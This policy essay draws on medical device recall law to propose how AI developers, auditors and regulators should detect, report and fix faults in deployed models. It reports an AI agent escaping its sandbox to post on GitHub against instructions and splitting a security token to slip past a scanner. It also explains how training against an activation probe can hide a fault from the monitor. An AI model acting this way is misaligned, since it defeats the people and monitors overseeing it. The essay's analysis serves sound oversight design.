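The developer first has to reproduce the fault. It can run the stored sessions through both versions, then change the tools, the standing instructions and the safeguards one at a time. Each session needs several runs. If the agent deletes the files in only a fifth of reruns, ten reruns will miss the fault about 11 percent of the time. OpenAI warns that replaying an agent's session may not reproduce its actions, because a model's output is partly random and nobody can rebuild the original environment perfectly.

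If the fault lies in the model itself, the next step is to examine its training. Anthropic traced the Russian replies from an early Claude Opus 4.6 to training examples that paired an English translation of the prompt with an answer in the original language. The cause can also be a combination of changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes in an update, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made GPT-4o flatter its users. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

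Testing each change separately would not find a fault that depends on several changes together. Ten changes allow 1,024 combinations, too many to train a model for each. Leaving out one change at a time takes ten training runs and would identify any change that the fault depends on, though it could fail if either of two changes could cause the fault on its own.

### What the developer has to keep

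A device maker can trace a fault to a batch only if it has marked its products. The FDA advises makers to code products by lot and to keep distribution records for longer than the product's expected life. Under part 806 in the eCFR, a report of a correction or removal includes the device's identifier, its lot or serial number, the number of devices affected, and the name and address of everyone who received the device.

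A model's public name is far less precise than a lot number. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all under the same name. An investigator needs the exact weights, system prompt, sampling settings and tool versions. The monitor changes too, so the log should record the probe and threshold used for each score. The developer also has to keep the weights of a withdrawn model so that investigators can examine the fault again.

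Storing all activations is impractical. In a model with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, they take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

The activations from an exchange of 1,000 tokens would fill 1.3 gigabytes, and those from 10 million exchanges a day would fill 13 petabytes. The text of the same 10 million exchanges takes up only about 40 gigabytes. A developer can keep the text for a limited time and recompute the activations when needed by passing the text through the same weights. This is much more reliable than rerunning an agent, because the model doesn't have to choose any words again. Small rounding differences remain, so the developer should also keep the original scores. For the 5,000 exchanges a day that raise an alarm, it could also store the activations of one layer, at about 80 gigabytes a day.

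For an agent, the text has to include everything the tools returned. Without the file listing that the agent saw before deleting something, an investigator can't tell whether the agent misread the listing or ignored it.

### Choosing a response

Device law distinguishes correction from removal. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers or rented ones, has a wider choice:

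| Response | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter threshold | The safeguard blocks more exchanges | It blocks more harmless ones too |
| Disabled function | The agent can no longer delete files, for example | Users lose it for legitimate work |
| Limited access | Only staff or selected customers can use the model | Those users still face the fault |
| Previous version | The faulty version goes out of use | Its predecessor's faults return |
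| Withdrawal | Nobody can use the model | Everything built on it stops |

The first two are corrections, and the last is a removal. Limiting access removes the model for some users, and returning to the previous version removes the faulty version while keeping the service running.

The recall class can determine how quickly a developer responds. The developer should stop a Class I fault within hours, using any measure shown to work, and withdraw the model if none does. It could have a day or two to contain a Class II fault before working on a permanent fix. A Class III fault can wait for the next scheduled update, provided the developer records it.

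A less drastic step can be more effective. Returning to the previous version wouldn't stop a jailbreak that works on both versions, but a tighter threshold might. A threshold on a weapons probe, however, wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files. For the 30 daily deletions, the best first step is to disable deletion or require the user's approval for it. This also prevents the 10 deletions a day that would still occur with the old version.

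### Telling users and checking the result

The FDA wants a recall letter to be brief, identify the exact product, explain the hazard and give specific instructions. The letter should leave out promotional material and anything else that might distract from the message, and give the recipient an easy way to reply. Customers who have passed the product on should tell their own customers.

Users of a hosted model still need such a letter, even if the developer can replace the model without their help, because the replacement doesn't undo what the model has already done. In the file-deletion example, the letter should include the dates when the faulty version ran and instructions for finding out which files are missing. If the fault was in code the model wrote, customers may still be running that code. A company that built a product on the model has to warn its own users, who may not know which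 model they were using.

A device maker then checks whether its customers received the notice and acted on it. The recall strategy sets what share of customers to contact, which can be 100 percent, between 10 and 100 percent, 10 percent, 2 percent or none. The maker reports progress to the FDA, usually every two to four weeks, until the agency ends the recall. The FDA ended the August 2010 ASR recall three years later.

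An AI developer can confirm from its logs that all traffic has moved to the corrected version, but it has to check separately that the fault has gone. If a correction brings the deletions down from 30 a day to 10, one day's count will be 3.7 standard deviations below the old average, so the improvement is obvious almost at once. A rare fault takes longer to rule out: if it occurred in one session in 1,000, the developer would have to examine about 3,000 sessions without finding a case to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. The developer should also run planted cases through the monitor, since a broken monitor would make any correction look successful.

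### The harm a recall does

Replacing a faulty hip implant requires surgery. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a hip revision at about 52,700 Australian dollars. Patients' average quality of life afterwards is 0.64 on a scale where 1 is full health, compared with 0.79 for people who never needed a revision. The study's model uses a death rate of 1.45 percent for revision and 1.03 percent for all causes. If surgery accounted for the difference, replacing all 93,000 ASR hips would have killed roughly 390 people, although both rates are highly uncertain.

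About seven in eight Australian patients still had their ASR hip implant after six years, so removing every implant would have put many people through a dangerous operation they did not need. Under the recall, surgeons stopped implanting the ASR, and patients were told to have check-ups at least once a year for five years. US law classifies such monitoring as a correction.

A developer can change a hosted model within hours, without anyone needing surgery, so it can act on weaker evidence than DePuy could. But a recall affects every user at once. A hospital record system that depends on the model might stop working in the middle of a shift, and a product tested with one version might fail with another. The FDA's list of considerations for a recall strategy includes "continued availability of essential products". For AI, that is a reason to keep the previous version ready to run and to warn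 critical users before a planned withdrawal.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are harder to recall than hip implants. DePuy could reach patients through their surgeons, but developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch, but they can't delete private copies or make their owners install anything. Because correction after release is unreliable, developers of open models need stronger evidence of safety before they publish.

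### Three suspensions

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The company had not tested for flattery before release. It went ahead because its other tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the update, even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

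OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the second case, in which the company suspended a model that was built to work alone for long periods and that only its staff could use. The model had been told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on the public site GitHub. On another task, it split a security token into two pieces to get it past a scanner. OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed some of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

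OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. Suspending the model could not undo that. The incident also shows why AI rules should not copy one exemption in device law. Device makers don't have to report a "stock recovery", in which they fix products that have never left their control or been released for sale or use. A hosted model that customers use wouldn't qualify, but a developer might claim the exemption for an internal model, even one that had acted on a public website.

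The US government forced the third suspension. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

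The concern was a technique, reported by researchers at Amazon, for getting round Fable's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the remedy as a single safety filter, which a government testing centre reviewed. Anthropic (2026) maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work. If so, the hazard was closer to Class II or III than to Class I, and a tighter safeguard would have been a proportionate first response. Withdrawing the model also damaged confidence in the supply. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American models if they thought the government could switch them off.

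Only the second suspension may have begun with a monitor. OpenAI says it noticed the behaviour during "limited, monitored internal use", but doesn't specify whether an automatic alarm or a member of staff detected it first. The GPT-4o reversal began with user feedback and usage data, and the Anthropic withdrawal began with an outside report. Neither company mentioned activation readings as the trigger in any of the three cases, so there is still no public example of the full path from an alarm based on a model's internals to a recall.

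### Why training against the alarm can hide the fault

An obvious way to correct a model is to train it until the probe stops raising alarms. The trouble is that the model can satisfy the probe without losing the fault. For a linear probe with raw score z = w · x + b, the smallest change to the activations that brings the score down to a threshold T is

Δx = −((z − T) / ‖w‖²) · w

This moves the activations in only one direction. In a layer of 8,192 numbers, the other 8,191 directions can stay the same, and if they carry enough information to produce the fault, the model will keep deleting files without triggering the probe.

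Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 sessions a month and the probe catches 900 of them. Training against the probe reduces the number of bad sessions to 500, but it also lowers the probe's sensitivity from 90 to 10 percent, so the probe catches only 50. A developer that still assumed 90 percent sensitivity would estimate 56 bad sessions instead of 500, and would overestimate how much the training had helped.

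Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* makes a similar argument about natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Anthropic keeps the original model fixed while it trains the one that writes the descriptions, so this training does not reward the original for activations that look innocent. If a developer began to reward innocent-looking descriptions, the method would become much less useful for audits. Dubach offers this as a warning, not an experimental result. He suggests that customers ask developers whether such readings have entered any training signal, and a regulator could ask the same.

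Milder forms of the problem arise without a penalty on the score. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms favours versions whose faults the probe misses as well as versions that behave better. Even training on correct behaviour can distort the monitor if all the examples come from alarms, because the remaining faults tend to be those the probe missed.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection to OpenAI's handling of its internal model. He praised the pause but argued that the new safeguards mostly caught the model's attempts to get round restrictions without removing its tendency to make them, and that repeated patching could teach a model to hide its misalignment. OpenAI reports that improving results on tests built from real incidents made the model safer in use, which suggests that training changed the model's behaviour as well. But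 OpenAI's account of the replay reports how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, not how often the model still attempted them. Knowing how often it did would help considerably to settle the disagreement.

A sounder repair starts with finding the cause. If faulty training examples or a badly chosen reward produced the behaviour, the developer should change those and retrain. If it can't find the cause, it can train the model on examples of correct behaviour in cases drawn from complaints and random samples as well as alarms, and judge the result by what the agent does. It should also keep at least one monitor and one set of test cases out of both training and the choice between versions. If the agent still deletes files in those tests but the alarms have stopped, the probe no longer works and the developer has to refit it. During the repair, the developer can still use the probe to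 block individual exchanges, provided its score doesn't feed back into training.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI medical devices face a related difficulty, because each correction to their software may need new approval. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, on which it issued guidance in August 2025. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point to a similar provision in Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, and complain that both regulators do not specify which results should trigger an update or a return to an older version.

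Their own system uses fixed rules to settle that question. It approves a new version only if the version passes every check, and rejects it if any safety measure falls below a set floor. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. The researchers tested the system on software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using records of 20,336 patients, with 4,067 set aside for testing. Over 11 simulated updates, the system approved eight versions, approved one with extra monitoring, sent one to clinicians for review and rejected one. The rejected version caught 42.8 percent of sepsis cases, below the required 65 percent.

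The system also compares each version with both its predecessor and a fixed standard. If a rule allowed each update to lose one percentage point of sensitivity relative to the last, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. Comparison with a fixed standard would reveal the decline. AI developers could do the same for their monitors by testing each refitted probe on the same held-back cases.

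General-purpose models are much harder to cover with such a plan. Sepsis software has one task, and doctors eventually learn whether its prediction was right, whereas a chatbot has many tasks and often nobody learns whether its answer was right. The GPT-4o update would probably have satisfied a plan based on OpenAI's tests at the time, since none of them measured flattery. A regulator could more safely approve narrow corrections in advance, such as moving a threshold within stated limits, disabling a tool or returning to a version that has already passed. Retraining the whole model should still need a fresh review, because it can change behaviour that nobody thought to test.

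In the last sepsis update, the system both rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one, leaving no version that was safe to use. A plan for an AI model should name a fallback for that situation. Anthropic already has one for single requests. When the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Before using the same fallback for a whole service, a developer would have to check that the older model doesn't share the fault and that they have enough computing capacity to run all the traffic on it.

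## Who should act on an alarm

So far the developer has done nearly everything: setting the thresholds, reading the alarms, deciding what to report and repairing the model. Device makers do most of the same work for their products, but device law also gives duties to hospitals, importers and outside inspectors. Four decades of records show how well that arrangement works.

### Duties in the device system

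| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker | Investigates complaints, reports deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and carries out recalls |
| Hospital (US) | Reports deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days |
| Importer (US) | Reports deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the maker, and malfunctions to the maker |
| Notified body (EU) | Certifies devices and audits the maker's surveillance |
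| Regulator | Receives reports, inspects makers and can order a recall |
| Registry | Follows patients whether or not anybody complains |

The hospital sees the injured patient and the device's manufacturer has the engineering files, so neither can easily work out what went wrong without the other. Hospitals in the United States don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU country authorises to certify devices. The maker chooses and pays it. The French company PIP passed its notified body's audits for years while filling breast implants with industrial silicone, which it hid when the auditors came. EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

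A registry doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but it usually has no power to act. The Australian hip registry identified the ASR's high failure rate in 2007 but could only publish the finding.

### What makers and hospitals leave out

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked hospitals about the most significant problems they had in 1984 with ten kinds of medical device. According to GAO's *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), 99 percent of the problems never reached the FDA. Hospitals told anyone outside about only around half of them, mostly in conversations with the maker or distributor. They told an outside organisation about fewer than half of the problems that had hurt a patient.

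The hospitals often repaired or replaced the faulty part, but this fixed the problem only at that hospital, and others had to discover it for themselves. Slightly more than half of the staff surveyed didn't know that the FDA had a system for reporting problems.

The survey covers the year before the FDA made reporting mandatory for makers, so it measures what people do without a legal duty. Even with that duty in place, GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the makers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Reports from makers almost quadrupled in the early 1990s, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, published in 1997, concluded that the FDA still did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the problems. Hospital staff still report little. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45 percent of health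 professionals had come across an adverse event with a device and about 17 percent had ever reported one, though results varied widely between the surveys it pooled.

Makers therefore supply nearly all the evidence. They file over 95 percent of the reports in the FDA's public database, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.43 million of these reports, from September 2019 to December 2022. Makers filed 71 percent within the 30-day limit and about 14 percent after it. The other 15 percent had missing or invalid dates. The release's figure of 1.2 million late reports includes that 15 percent, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, including 1,004 of deaths, were clearly late, and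 two thirds of the 600,000 arrived more than six months after the maker learned of the event.

Three makers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that most makers can meet the deadline. The researchers drew the same conclusion and urged the FDA to send warning letters and follow them up, according to MedTech Dive. An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of frontier developers, so it could check every one.

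For two decades, the FDA itself let makers of certain devices send summaries of injuries and malfunctions to an internal database that the public could not see. It published the summaries in 2019, after journalists investigated. They covered 5.7 million incidents, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. The public database held 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the summaries. A surgeon who looked up staplers after one misfired would have thought the problem was rare. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* describes a surgeon who instead surveyed leading colleagues and found that more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew someone who had.

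The FDA said the summaries were for well-understood problems and freed its staff to look for new ones. That justifies summarising reports, but not hiding them. The programme's successor is open to 87 percent of device types, and a single entry in the public database can represent 156 events. Quarterly summaries of minor model faults could hide the number of cases in the same way unless regulators published them with that number in a field that software can add up.

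### The record of AI-enabled devices

Medical devices that contain AI are the closest existing test of device surveillance on software that learns from data. Dolin and colleagues note that few of them come with a plan for monitoring after release. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, makers had recalled 5.8 percent of these devices, while only 5.2 percent had any adverse event reports.

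*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in individual devices. The researchers looked up 903 AI-enabled devices in the FDA's public database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no report or notice in either source. The researchers searched by maker and device name, so they may have missed some entries, but public reports seem to have given no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

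The reports that do exist seldom establish whether the algorithm was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 of them. About 25 percent were potentially related to AI, and another 35 percent contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 safety events. Of these, 82 percent involved the data going into the AI, and only 11 percent involved the device itself, including its algorithm.

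*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports and found many that were incomplete or misleading. None gave the event's location. Two recorded a death, but according to their text the device was not to blame in either case. Some of the "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as loading an expired test strip into a glucose meter. Two products accounted for 63 percent of the reports, perhaps only because their makers were more diligent than others.

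Babic and colleagues also describe a fault that nobody could report from a single case. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. A doctor with one healthy patient can't tell that the device is badly wrong, because an 80 percent chance allows for that result. Only someone with records of many patients can find the fault. The researchers propose that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

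That is an argument for giving a central role to whoever holds the most data, which for a hosted AI model is the developer.

### The developer and its business customers

Only the developer of a hosted model can read its activations, withhold an answer, and restore an earlier version within hours. The developer also loses money when it withholds answers or restores an earlier version.

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, and a newly found fault has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage in the two days it takes to fix. Suspending the model costs $20 million in revenue and avoids an expected loss of $100 million, so it is worthwhile. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, so leaving the model running is cheaper for the developer.

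OpenAI's two suspensions show that a developer can act quickly without an order, but neither was a hard test. Users were already complaining publicly about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the other model had no paying customers. A harder test would be a profitable model with a fault that only the developer can detect. Philips was in roughly that position with its foam complaints, and it waited for years.

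A business that builds on the model can see harm more easily than the developer can. A hospital, for example, would know that a medication record had disappeared, while the developer might know only that a probe score was high. But the hospital can't read the model's activations, and it may not be able to tell whether the problem came from the model, the hospital's own instructions or another program.

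Businesses are also likely to do what the hospitals did in 1984, and restore the file, change the instructions and carry on without reporting the problem. If customers reported 1 percent of the unauthorised deletions by the agent whose rate rose from 10 to 30 a day, the developer would receive about three reports a month before the fault and nine a month after it. It would need about a month to be reasonably sure that the rate had changed, whereas its own confirmed alarms would show the change in a day.

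The developer still needs customers' reports to find out what an alarm led to. It could give each session an identifier and ask customers to return it with a short account of the outcome. Under the EU's AI Act, businesses that use high-risk systems will have to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, but those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For other uses, the developer would have to require incident reports in its contracts.

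### Auditors, regulators and a shared pool

An outside auditor examining the alarms doesn't lose revenue when a model is suspended, but it may lose the developer as a client if it is too strict. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor, or by limiting how long one firm can audit the same developer. The auditor should send its findings to the regulator and the developer's board at the same time, so that managers can't soften them first.

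The PIP case shows the danger of relying on auditors who see only what the company prepares for them. An AI auditor should send test attacks through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify, then check the logs for the alarms. If a developer claims its monitor catches 90 percent of known attacks but the true figure is 80 percent, 300 test attacks would produce about 240 alarms instead of 270, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

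A regulator can compel a developer to act, and can hold its competitors to the same rule so that a cautious company doesn't lose customers to them. But it usually learns of a problem late, and it can fall behind when reports increase faster than its capacity to deal with them, as GAO found in 1997. Regulators can also overreact, as the US government did with its June 2026 export controls if Anthropic's account is right. A regulator is therefore a good choice to settle disputes about alarms, but not to read them in the first place.

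If managers tell staff to leave alarms unread, auditors and regulators will hear about those alarms only if an employee tells them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes "trust but verify" as its guiding principle and supports outside evaluation, adverse event reporting and clear protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

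A shared body could find patterns too small for any one developer to notice. Suppose five developers each normally confirm two attacks of a certain kind a week, and one week each confirms four. Each developer alone would see a count that occurs by chance about one week in seven. Together they have 20 cases against an expected 10, which would occur by chance about once in 290 weeks. The Mynx registry likewise combined data from hospitals that each had too few patients to find the problem alone.

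The shared body could not pool probe scores, because a score of 0.9 on one model's probe isn't comparable with 0.9 on another's. Developers would have to share confirmed cases, attack prompts and counts, sorted under common definitions. They would also need legal assurance that sharing safety data with competitors doesn't break competition law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already have an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but a body run by the industry can't make its members act on a warning.

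### Letting outsiders in

Most flagged conversations are harmless, and some are intimate. Sending an auditor activations instead of text would not protect users' privacy, because tools such as activation oracles can recover some of the surrounding text from the activations. Test attacks written by the auditor avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the developer's staff wrongly dismiss real alarms, so the auditor has to read some real conversations.

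An auditor can reread fewer alarms by choosing them well. In the running example, the monitor raises 5,000 alarms a day, 9 of them true. Suppose the developer's reviewers dismissed every true alarm. An auditor that reread 500 alarms at random would find no dangerous exchange 41 percent of the time, and might conclude that the reviewers were doing well. If it instead drew the 500 from the 1,400 a day that a second monitor ranks highest, which include 8 of the 9 true ones, it would find none only about 6 percent of the time.

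An outside auditor would need about 25 hours to reread 500 alarms. Doing this once a quarter would expose roughly one conversation in 1.8 million to the auditor, who could read them at the developer's offices, with names removed, and take away only the counts.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an auditor can measure a monitor's error rates without knowing the probe's weights or how the model was built. Checking whether the developer trained the model against its own probe is more intrusive, because it requires access to training records. But regulators in other industries routinely handle confidential material, as the FDA does when it reviews manufacturers' designs, and the AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to keep such information secret.

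The monitor's own security deserves more weight, because an attacker who could see probe scores could reword a request until the score fell below the threshold. Attackers could also learn from published test results. If a monitor caught 270 of 300 attacks, publishing that rate would reveal little, but publishing the 30 missed attacks would give attackers 30 that work. The developer and the auditor should see the misses at once, other developers should get a warning if their models might share the weakness, and the public should see the detection rate.

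Lack of expertise is the hardest obstacle to remove quickly. Judging a conversation about nerve agents takes a chemist, and many of the people who can interpret a model's activations work for the developers. GAO's 1989 review found that the FDA's system could not handle the volume and types of reports it received, even though medical devices were a much more familiar technology. An auditor can start with work that needs less specialist knowledge, such as counting missed test attacks, which requires sound statistics but no theory of what the activations mean. Government laboratories could supply chemists and biologists to label the most dangerous cases.

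### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see the activations when someone else runs it. Companies that host such models for customers do, and software for running probes on those activations already exists. These companies are the natural candidates to take over the developer's monitoring duties.

Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an importer or distributor that changes a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. A similar rule for AI could make a hosting company responsible for monitoring the model it serves, and a company that retrains the model responsible for retesting the probe. The original developer could help by giving hosting companies a tested probe and threshold privately, since publishing them with the weights would let attackers practise evading them.

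Nobody can monitor a copy of an open model on a private computer if its owner doesn't want them to. For these copies, society has to rely on evidence from outside the model, such as reports from victims, security firms and the police. But outside researchers can study an open model's internals without asking permission, so they can look for weaknesses in the published weights and warn the hosting companies, though they can't measure how often anyone exploits those weaknesses.

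### Powers in force

The EU has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, itself or through independent experts. It can request access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. "Technical means" is probably broad enough to cover activations, though the AI Act doesn't mention them here. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

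Such a fine could change the decision of the developer that earns $10 million a day. Its annual turnover would be about $3.65 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $110 million. If leaving the fault in place carried even a one in ten chance of that fine, suspending the model would be cheaper.

The United States relies mainly on promises from companies. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

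In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the incidents of 2026 better than it describes weapons requests.

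These pledges create roughly the roles a surveillance system needs: a team to read alarms, an auditor to check the team and a committee to settle disagreements. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that broke its pledge by missing a date would not be breaking the law. Each company also hires its own auditor, as device makers do with notified bodies.

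### A division of decisions

The table below is a proposal for who should decide at each level of alarm. It assumes that the developer appoints a safety officer who reports to the independent board committee and has no responsibility for sales. One person can stop a function or a model, but restarting it requires the committee's approval and an auditor's test, because a mistaken restart can do far more harm than a mistaken stop. A mistaken stop usually interrupts service for some hours, and customers who can't do without the model can use a fallback version.

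The classes are the same as those for device recalls, from Class I for the most serious hazards to Class III for the least serious. EU law already provides a basis for the regulator's right to overrule when the risks are most serious, but the United States would need new legislation.

| Level of alarm | Who decides | Within what time | Who is told | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the blocking threshold | Monitoring software | Before the answer is complete | The user | A reviewer, if the user appeals |
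| Alarm ranked high enough for human review | A reviewer at the developer | 24 hours | Nobody outside the developer | A second reviewer, or the auditor after rereading it |
| Confirmed minor case (Class III) | A reviewer | Fix by the next scheduled update | The regulator and the public, in a quarterly summary | The safety officer |
| Confirmed serious case (Class I or II) | The safety officer | Containment within hours for Class I and two days for Class II | Affected businesses at once; the regulator within 24 hours if danger is imminent, otherwise 15 days | The regulator |
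| Signal that other causes can't explain | The safety officer, who opens an investigation | Two working days | The auditor, the regulator and the shared body | The auditor, if the officer declines to investigate |
| Class I fault that no smaller measure contains | The safety officer, who withdraws the model | Hours | All customers and the regulator | The board committee, with written reasons to the regulator, which has the final say |
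| Return to service | The board committee, after the auditor's test | No deadline | All customers and the regulator | The regulator |

Suppose the file-deleting agent deletes a hospital's medication record at nine on Monday morning. The probe for unauthorised actions raises an alarm, and a second monitor ranks the alarm near the top of the queue. A reviewer reads the alarm by nine on Tuesday and confirms that nobody authorised the deletion. Because a missing record could kill a patient, the safety officer treats the fault as Class I. By noon she has disabled deletion for all customers and told the hospital which file to restore. Patients may already be getting the wrong dose, so she notifies the regulator by Wednesday morning.

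On Wednesday the developer's daily counts also show that deletions rose from 10 to 30 when the new version came out, and that new users and changed thresholds don't explain the rise. She has until Friday to open an investigation. The head of product objects that large customers need the agent to delete temporary files. He can appeal to the board committee, but he can't turn the function back on. The committee can turn it back on once the auditor has run its own deletion tests on the corrected agent, but the regulator can still refuse.
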